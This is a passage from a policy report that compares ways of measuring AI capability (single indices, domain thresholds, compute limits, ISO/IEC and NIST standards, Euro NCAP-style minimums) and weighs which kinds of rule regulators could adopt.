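DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, yet its overall score was 199 points lower. Under this method, that gap means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving any given task, which is clearly wrong for the mathematics problems.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 has a similar problem. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead implies that its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In the table, its odds were about five times DeepSeek's on the hacking challenges but only 1.3 times on FrontierScience. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks these ratios, so they need not reach 14, but the large difference between subjects suggests that a single capability level describes DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly.

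Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open-weight models, objected that three benchmarks produced most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest, nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also thought that CAISI's simple testing software held models back, because developers train them to work with more elaborate tools. Brand thinks the true gap between open models and the leaders is smaller than Lambert does.

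The objection to the three benchmarks is only partly convincing. Both models got nearly everything right on most of the other benchmarks, so any real difference had to show up on the harder tests. Keeping questions secret also prevents developers from training on them. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to favor one model. But ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, and the five areas had equal weight, so a single set of puzzles may have made up as much as a fifth of the result.

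Other estimates of the lag vary considerably:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from any country had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.
- DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

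These figures cover different groups of models and periods, but the choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* compared when open and closed models first reached given scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, probably because some developers train on public questions or very similar ones. According to the analysis, the private figure may be too high, because outside companies often host the open models during private tests and may not run them quite correctly.

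Sources also disagreed about whether the gap was growing. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant. The answer can depend on whether the gap is measured in points or in months. Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month and a rival is 40 points, or eight months, behind. If the leader speeds up to 10 points a month and the rival stays eight months behind, the gap eventually grows to 80 points.

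Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, makes the more basic complaint that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which capabilities the models have. An official who wants to know whether Chinese developers are catching up in general can still learn something from the eight-month figure, if it comes with a range of uncertainty, but one who has to protect hospitals from hackers needs the cybersecurity results.

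### A separate score for hacking

CAISI soon began to report hacking ability separately. For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one statistical model to all its benchmarks and another to the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. It could therefore estimate a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity than overall.

CAISI had also changed the tests behind its overall score. The 15 benchmarks it described in July covered four areas and no longer included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. GLM-5.2's lag of about six months is therefore not strictly comparable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of eight. Some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tests.

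Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, dropped the overall score in a preliminary joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

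A single score can hide differences in ability even within hacking. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Someone worried about small, badly defended companies would focus on Kimi K3's one success against the network, while someone responsible for a widely used browser would care more about its 41 failures. UK AISI and CAISI also had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

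### Compute thresholds and federal bills in the United States

American states have mostly copied the EU's idea of a compute threshold but set it ten times as high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California imposes its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a poor guide to a model's capability, but the revenue threshold exempts small companies and universities from these duties.

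A compute threshold has an advantage over any test score because a developer can calculate roughly how much computation a model will need before training it, while a test score is available only afterwards. The threshold can also vary by danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set compute thresholds according to what a model might be used for. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the figure to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

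Congress was discussing three major proposals in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
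- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Unlike the thresholds above, a limit on capability growth would need a unit of capability so that a regulator could measure how much a developer had added in a year.

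The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of unit would matter. A limit based on the Artificial Analysis index would have allowed Astra's release, because the index at first showed no difference between the two models. A limit based on AISI's hardest simulated network would probably have forbidden it, because only Astra could take over that network. Developers would also have a strong reason to slow down only on the chosen measure. A regulator could instead limit the growth of training computation, which has an exact unit, but better methods and data would still let capabilities grow.

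### Company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies set their own thresholds, mostly for particular dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each, based on what a model could do. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" for separate risks. A high score on a general index does not by itself trigger any of these levels.

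Self-improvement is harder to separate from general capability, because the danger is that AI development as a whole speeds up. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines one sign of the Critical level as a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anyone can measure the time in weeks, but someone has to judge whether a new step is as large as the one from o1 to o3, so the definition depends on a unit of capability.

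Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, whether the acceleration is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication, saying it could help other developers speed up too. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check how METR measured the acceleration.

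## What do technical standards say about measuring AI capability?

The main technical standards for AI mostly list separate properties, such as accuracy and robustness, and leave others to decide how much each one matters. None of them contains a scale of intelligence. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, methods or requirements, so that a buyer and a developer in different countries mean the same thing by "robust".

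Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the best-known AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in a joint AI committee called SC 42. Government agencies and industry groups also publish guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Laws often refer to standards because legislators rarely want to write testing methods themselves.

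When the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, their members in 34 countries had to make it a national standard by December 2023 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. These requirements did not apply to AI developers.

The second step gives some standards legal weight under the EU AI Act. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Developers can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard.

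A buyer can also bind a seller to a standard by writing it into their contract. Governments buy a lot of software, so their contracts can spread a testing method without a new law. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

### Narrow and general AI

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that other AI standards draw on, defines two types of AI system. Narrow AI is "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem", and general AI handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance". In a note, ISO/IEC 22989 adds that people often use "artificial general intelligence" in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can.

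A chatbot that writes passable letters, code and recipes arguably meets the main definition in ISO/IEC 22989 but may fall far short of the stronger one. The standard doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range or who decides what is satisfactory. It also provides no scale for ranking two systems that both count as general.

The vocabulary defines "AI system" by its outputs, such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and has no entry for intelligence among its general AI terms. Its introduction says that words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" are not meant to suggest that machines are like people. It lists properties for comparing products, such as robustness, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy.

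### Quality as a list of properties

ISO/IEC 25059 organizes such properties into a *quality model*, a structured list of what to check in an AI system. It extends an older model for ordinary software, whose headings include functional suitability (whether the software does what its users need), reliability and security. The standard was published in 2023, but the definitions below come from a 2022 draft, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems*.

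| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The system gives correct results with the precision needed |
| Functional adaptability | It learns from data or earlier actions and uses this in later predictions |
| Robustness | It maintains its level of performance under any circumstances |
| User controllability | A user can intervene appropriately and in time |
| Intervenability | An operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |
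| Transparency | The people concerned receive appropriate information about the system |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | The system reduces potential risks to society |

Suppose a program correctly reads 95% of breast scans from one hospital's machines and 70% from another's. Under this model, the first figure is evidence of functional correctness and the drop is evidence of poor robustness. A buyer who saw only the 82.5% average would not know that the program misread 30% of the scans at one hospital. Robustness, as defined, can't be tested in full because nobody can try a system under all circumstances, so the result depends on which circumstances evaluators choose.

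The draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. A companion document on how to evaluate quality (ISO/IEC, 2024) also covers the properties separately. Under functional suitability, for example, it includes completeness, correctness, appropriateness and adaptability.

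For testing methods, the draft refers readers to another series, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2 gives an overview of how to test AI systems. Part 3 covers verification (roughly, checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (roughly, checking that it meets its users' needs). The series adapts methods from software testing. A tester starts from the requirements and risks of a particular system, so the tests produce findings about that system rather than a position on a general scale.

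The standards divide quality into several dimensions, but this does not amount to a theory that intelligence has many dimensions. Robustness and transparency are not kinds of intelligence, and someone who firmly believes in a single general ability could accept every entry in the table. The standards mostly do not address how abilities are structured.

### European standards for the AI Act

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The request covers ten subjects:

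- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

The list does not include intelligence or general capability. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate each system is and which measures they used. Developers of a tool that screens job applicants can therefore report different measures from developers of one that marks exams.

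A conformity assessment ends in a single verdict, but a system passes only if it meets every requirement, so excellent accuracy cannot make up for weak cybersecurity. The standards are still overdue, and they mainly concern systems with a defined purpose, not the general-purpose models that the compute threshold covers.

### What the American guidance asks evaluators to state

NIST has come closer to addressing how to measure capability itself. In January 2026 its center CAISI published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the test and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective.

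According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to state:

- how they intend to use the results
- which capability or other construct (the concept behind the test) they want to measure
- what each benchmark actually measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or is only a proxy
- how uncertain the scores are
- claims that go no further than the evidence

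The second and third requests are about construct validity. NIST gives the example of people citing a benchmark's accuracy scores on mathematics problems as evidence of mathematical reasoning. Under the draft, an evaluator could report the accuracy directly but would need a further argument for the claim about reasoning.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on this draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define the construct precisely, list what they have left out, and check whether the construct has components. If it does, they should measure the components separately or make sure one does not distort the measurement of another, as reading ability can distort a test of arithmetic.

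This advice permits overall scores if they are constructed carefully. An evaluator could define "overall capability" as the equally weighted average of five areas, publish the results for each and comply with most of the advice. CAISI's own estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months follows it fairly well. The estimate's weak point is its definition of overall capability, because equal weights are convenient but not necessarily right for judging international competition.

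The network's guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. Even if an evaluator reports nine well-defined scores, a reader may still reduce them to a claim that one model is smarter than another.

#### Two objections to the draft

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied NIST's draft guidance to the question of whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), written with 17 other organisations, concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure and why. Even a well-run test of general helpfulness would miss steering. The organisations asked NIST to require tests for discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment, with separate results for each legally protected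 group.

The other objection concerns reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. The researchers recommend reporting four things besides accuracy:

- consistency, or whether a system does the same thing each time
- robustness, or whether it copes with changed conditions and rewording
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
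- safety, or how much harm its failures do

They argue that industries such as aviation and nuclear power learned decades ago not to judge a system by a single performance number. But they also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one measure of reliability to compare models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Reliability improved only marginally by this measure, while accuracy rose steadily. Combining the scores seems reasonable here because it shows a trend, and they left out safety, where an average could hide a rare disaster.

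Evaluators may also define the same word differently. At a Stanford workshop on AI measurement, the organisers read out provocative statements and asked participants to stand in the part of the room that matched their view. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in AI, or on whether it exists as a core property of these systems. Two laboratories could both follow AI 800-2 faithfully and publish "reasoning" scores that measure different things, although readers could find this out from the definitions each laboratory would have stated.

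### From twelve hazards to one grade

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots on many categories of hazard but gives each one a single overall grade. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, hate, and breaches of privacy. A chatbot receives thousands of prompts that invite a harmful answer, and software judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons sets the grade by comparing the chatbot's share of violating responses with that of a reference system based on openly available models.

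| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its responses in every category, while a chatbot breaks them in 0.5% of responses in eleven categories and 15% in the twelfth, suicide and self-harm. If the categories have equal numbers of prompts, the chatbot breaks the rules in about 1.7% of responses overall, which earns it a grade of Good. Its grade in the twelfth category would be Poor. MLCommons also publishes grades for individual hazards, so a careful buyer could discover the problem, but advertisements would probably give only the overall grade.

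The grade also depends on the reference system. If MLCommons replaced that system with a safer one, a chatbot could fall from Good to Fair without changing. Only the Excellent grade has a fixed limit. AILuminate does not measure intelligence. A very simple chatbot that refused every request would do extremely well, which is reasonable for a safety test but not for a test of capability.

NIST has tried to produce an overall score while keeping its components visible. *Branching Out* (2025) describes measurement trees, in which each figure summarises the ones below it, up to a single overall score. A reader can trace a poor score down to the figures that caused it. NIST used such a tree for its Contextual Robustness Index in a pilot evaluation. A tree's overall score still depends on how the indicators are weighted, and NIST says it intends to explore different weights.

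A more recent NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), lets organisations design their own assessments. They start from their objectives, then put a system through a set of events that produce data on the concepts they care about. This fits the evaluation to its purpose, but organisations that choose different events will find it hard to compare their results.

### Where the single scale comes in

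Standards are much less likely than public discussion of AI to treat intelligence as a single dimension. The assumption appears mainly in leaderboards and legal thresholds. It also appears in graded benchmarks such as AILuminate, although AILuminate grades safety.

One reason may be that quality standards were designed for products with a stated purpose. Functional correctness is easy to define for software that reads breast scans, because it's clear what counts as a correct answer. A general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, so ISO/IEC 25059 can list the qualities to evaluate but not the tasks to test them on. A leaderboard is far more convenient for a buyer who wants to compare such models quickly.

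Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring how capable a model is and for finding the risks it poses. A test that is good enough for the first purpose may be useless for the second. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to show that their evaluation results are internally valid, hold outside the test and can be reproduced. But the compute threshold that usually brings a model under the code does not have to meet these conditions.

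Contracts could give a single score legal force even if no standards body intended it. If a hospital required its suppliers to hold a "Very Good" grade from AILuminate, meeting the benchmark's cut-off would become an obligation, and suppliers would have good reason to work on their overall grade before the hazards that matter most to patients. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST's August draft warns of this effect, in which a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. The hospital could avoid much of the problem by also requiring minimum grades for self-harm and medical advice.

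## Which options do regulators have?

A hospital that requires an overall safety grade and a minimum grade for self-harm is using one of six kinds of rule that regulators could adopt for AI models:

1. one index or compute threshold
2. a general score as a screen, followed by tests in each domain
3. a separate threshold in each domain, any of which triggers duties
4. a composite index with a minimum in every domain
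5. compulsory publication of a capability profile, without a threshold
6. rules based on use, reach or harm

Five invented models, scored out of 100, show how the rules differ.

| Model | General reasoning | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 55 | 95 | 40 | 40 | 57.5 |
| C | 75 | 20 | 90 | 50 | 58.75 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 61.25 |
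| E | 20 | 95 | 10 | 10 | 33.75 |

Suppose a model can help someone cause serious harm if it scores at least 80 in hacking, biology or persuasion. Then only models B, C and E are dangerous. The table below covers the first four rules, because the last two do not use these scores to impose duties.

| Rule | Models with duties | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models with duties |
|---|---|---|---|
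| Average of at least 60 | A, D | B, C, E | A, D |
| Average of at least 55, then at least 80 in any domain | B, C | E | None, but A and D take the tests |
| At least 80 in any domain | B, C, E | None | None |
| Average of at least 60, and at least 50 in every domain | A, D | B, C, E | A, D |

The average misclassifies all five models. The domain thresholds classify all five correctly, but only because the example defines danger in the same way. If serious harm instead required a score of at least 65 in both hacking and persuasion, as it might for an attack that starts by tricking an employee, model A would be the only dangerous one. The average would flag it, but the domain thresholds would not.

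The two kinds of error harm different people. When a rule catches a harmless model, its developer pays for tests and paperwork, and customers may pay more or wait longer. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that this burden could be heaviest for small companies. When a rule misses a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose computers stop working after an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some groups will tolerate unnecessary audits more readily than missed dangers, while others will do the opposite.

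### One index or one compute threshold

The practical argument for using one number is that developers, regulators and courts can all see whether a rule applies, whichever theory of intelligence is correct. With a compute threshold, developers can know this before they train a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run.

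A single score can also be cheap to produce. Hobbhahn and colleagues, who proposed a single benchmark score for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Within those limits, their six benchmarks would cost at most $6,000 and take at most 18 days of work.

A fixed index also makes selective reporting harder, because a developer cannot leave out poor results if the regulator sets the tests and weights in advance. A developer who can choose which results to publish will choose flattering ones, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro suggests.

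Economists and statisticians have had similar arguments about country rankings. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the Joint Research Centre, accepts that a single index is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and can make governments more accountable. But it warns that an index can hide serious failings in some dimensions, and that weights are essentially value judgements. This includes equal weights, which can also hide the lack of any evidence for that choice.

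In the example, no choice of weights would solve the problem. A scores 70 whatever the weights, so an index that catches E but not A must score E above 70. That requires putting more than two thirds of the weight on hacking, which keeps C's score below 44, so the index would miss C. The regulator could catch every dangerous model by lowering the threshold for the ordinary average to 33, but that would also catch A and D.

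A compute threshold has other weaknesses. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, so a fixed threshold that only the leading models exceed will soon cover many ordinary ones. Regulators also rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A developer might stay below the threshold through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

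Researchers disagree about how serious these weaknesses are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions in the literature: that compute thresholds are desirable if regulators design them well, that regulators should avoid them, and that they work only in combination with more direct measures of risk. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calls compute the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but would not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

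### A general screen followed by domain tests

Vanschoren's study, also written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a two-tier screen of this kind. Every general-purpose model first takes fairly cheap tests of general capability. Models that score above a minimum then take thorough tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most weak models need no further testing, which saves their developers money and lets the regulator's few experts concentrate on the strong ones.

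In the example, A, B, C and D pass a screen with a cut-off at an average score of 55. The domain tests then identify B and C as dangerous and clear A and D. E never reaches the second tier, so nobody discovers that it is as good at hacking as B. A screen that used only the general reasoning score, with the same cut-off, would give the same result.

Vanschoren anticipates this problem and adds two exceptions. Models intended for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, go to the second tier whatever their general score. So do models that show warning signs of manipulation or loss of human control in the first tier. Neither exception clearly covers E. Its developer could sell it as an ordinary programming tool, and because it is weak at persuasion, it would probably not show warning signs of manipulation.

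A regulator could close the gap by adding short, rough tests of hacking and biology to the first tier. Rough tests would be enough because a model that scores 95 will stand out even if the result is off by 10 or 15 points. If a score of 70 or higher on either test led to full testing, E would join the other four models in the second tier. All five would then bear the expense of full testing, but a weak model without such a strength would still avoid it.

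The example exaggerates how often a general screen would fail, because real models' scores on different tests are much more closely correlated. In Zhu's study, a model's average on other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in its scores on a hidden one. Suppose that hacking scores track the average equally closely and that both follow a bell curve. A screen that selects the top fifth of models by average score would then have about a 10% chance of missing a model that beats 95% of the others at hacking. If the screen selected the top half, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

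A loose screen is therefore fairly safe for models whose developers try to improve everything at once. It is much less safe for a model trained for one purpose, because the usual correlations between abilities may not hold. Such models may be rare, but a criminal group or a specialist company would have reason to build one.

Using a screen to decide which models get full domain tests saves money but could miss a dangerous model. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, full tests cost $200,000 per model, and the screen selects 20 models for them. Skipping full tests on the other 80 saves $16 million. If missing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage, the saving is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a miss is below 1.6%. The public would bear most of that risk, even though most of the savings would go to developers.

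### A separate threshold in each domain

A rule with separate thresholds imposes duties on any model that scores high in one dangerous domain, whatever its other scores. This suits dangers that arise independently, because a model's ignorance of biology doesn't make its hacking skills less dangerous. The regulator can also match duties to the danger. For example, B's developer might have to restrict hacking tools, while C's would have to filter questions about dangerous viruses.

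The largest AI companies already have thresholds for particular dangers, but these are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) examined whether they could become common minimum standards. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on what a model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model is likely to cause. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had no threshold for hacking.

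Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one company's weak threshold pressures its competitors to match it. They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, though companies could still be stricter.

The evidence does not yet support a numerical threshold in every domain. Anterola and colleagues worked out an illustrative method for setting one for hacking, but found too little data on biological risk to justify any minimum there. A regulator who chose 80 for biology would be guessing. Regulators could set a cautious provisional threshold and revise it, but developers would lose some of the legal certainty that makes thresholds attractive.

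More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, four tests will flag about 19% of harmless models and ten tests about 40%. If regulators required a second positive result on the same test before duties apply, four tests would wrongly flag only about 1%. But a test that detects a dangerous model 90% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time, so regulators would miss more dangerous models.

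Without a screen, every developer has to pay for every test, even on small models that are almost certainly harmless. The rule also covers only the dangers it lists, so thresholds for hacking, biology and persuasion would not catch a model that was unusually good at evading human control.

### A composite with a minimum in every domain

A composite index can limit how far strengths make up for weaknesses by using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. The OECD handbook gives the example of two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

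The geometric mean also increases most when a country improves its lowest scores. Raising one of the first country's 1s to a 2 increases its result by 19%, while raising a 6 to a 7 increases the second country's result by only 4%. But a very high score can make up for a low one, so a regulator who considers some failings unacceptable needs a minimum score for each indicator.

#### How car safety ratings do it

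The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars, has used minimums for years. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores each car out of 100 in four areas:

- safe driving, such as monitoring whether the driver is paying attention
- avoiding crashes
- protecting people in a crash
- safety after a crash, such as helping rescuers get people out

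Five stars normally require at least 80% in every area, four stars 70%, and so on down to 40% for one star. The minimums are lower for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

Euro NCAP would give two stars to a car that scored 55% for safety after a crash and 100% in the other three areas, although the car's weighted average would be 95.5%. Euro NCAP calculates that average but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

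Under an earlier version of the scheme, the Fiat Punto became the first car to get no stars. Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating* gives the car's scores as 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology. According to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017), the first three were good enough for at least two stars. The car had almost no modern technology for avoiding crashes, but buyers who saw only the average of about 37% might have thought it mediocre in every respect.

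With strict minimums, a tiny change in one score can make a rating jump. Among the first three areas, the current protocol therefore lets up to 5 spare points count towards a neighbouring area. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that good performance in one area can partly make up for a shortfall in the next. Better brakes, for example, may prevent a crash that would have tested the airbags. But no matter how well a car scores elsewhere, it cannot get five stars if its protection for a critical part of the body, such as the head or chest, gets the worst rating.

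Data from real crashes support the ratings. *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, covers 202,360 two-car crashes reported by Swedish police. The risk of fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. Newer cars tend to be safer in many ways, which may account for part of the difference. The study did not test whether minimums predict injuries better than an average does.

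A car safety rating can be less reliable for a single model than for groups of cars. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, with the caveat that the relationship might be weaker for individual models. This matters for AI because a legal threshold applies to one AI model at a time.

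#### Would the same method work for AI?

High scores in Euro NCAP's tests mean that a car is safe, whereas a high hacking score may mean that an AI model is dangerous. Imposing duties only on models that reach a minimum score in every domain would therefore have perverse results. In the example, D has duties because it averages at least 60 and scores at least 50 in every domain. If its developer lowered its persuasion score from 50 to 49, the duties would disappear. B, C and E would escape duties because each has a weakness unrelated to the danger it poses.

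Minimums make much more sense for certifying quality. A government department that wanted a dependable general assistant could require an average of 60 and at least 50 in every domain, and would then choose between A and D. Minimums could also apply to safeguards. A model that reliably refused to help with biological weapons but readily helped with cyberattacks would fail, even if its average refusal rate was high.

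To apply the method to dangerous abilities, a regulator would have to reverse the scores. Subtracting each score from 100 gives a kind of safety margin, and requiring a margin of more than 20 in every domain is equivalent to a threshold of 80 in any domain. Regulators would still lack the kind of evidence Euro NCAP has, because there is no comparably large record of AI-assisted attacks to check the tests against.

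### Publishing a profile without a threshold

A regulator could require every developer to publish scores in the same set of domains without attaching any duties to the scores. Nobody would have to choose weights or decide that 80 is dangerous and 79 is not. A clinic could avoid a model that was weak in biology, and an insurer could ask for better defences from a client that used B or E.

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between people who want to combine indicators into one total and people who would stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider any weighting arbitrary. Publishing scores without a threshold takes the second approach. It could also give regulators the data to set thresholds later, since they would see how scores vary across models and could compare them with incidents.

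The disadvantage is that nobody has to act on the scores. E's developer could publish a score of 95 for hacking and still sell the model to anyone, and the score might attract criminals. To avoid attracting them, developers could send detailed results on dangerous abilities to the regulator and publish only a summary, but the public would then be less able to check the results.

Publication also moves the risk of error to readers. A large bank can employ people to interpret a profile, but a small clinic may add up the scores or rely on the one the salesperson emphasises. To keep selective reporting from returning, regulators would need to prescribe the tests and check some of the results themselves. They would then be doing much of the work a threshold requires without its main benefit, the power to make a developer fix a problem.

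### Rules based on use, reach or harm

Some rules need no measure of intelligence. A regulator can set requirements for an AI system according to what people use it for, how many people use it or how much harm it is likely to cause.

In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) defend rules based on how a system is used. They analysed a database of more than 20,000 AI tasks and argue that a system that predicts the shape of proteins needs different tests from one that writes text. They also cite Howard Gardner's weakly supported theory of multiple intelligences, but their argument does not depend on it, because a program that reads medical scans should read them accurately however many dimensions intelligence has.

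Rules based on use are clearest when a product has a stated purpose. Kerry and Mishra note that general-purpose tools are taking over work that specialised systems used to do, which makes such rules harder to apply. One model may draft legal letters and summarise patients' records, so its users could fall under several sets of rules. The burden would then rest largely on law firms and hospitals, which cannot change how the model works, while criminals would ignore the rules.

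#### Counting users

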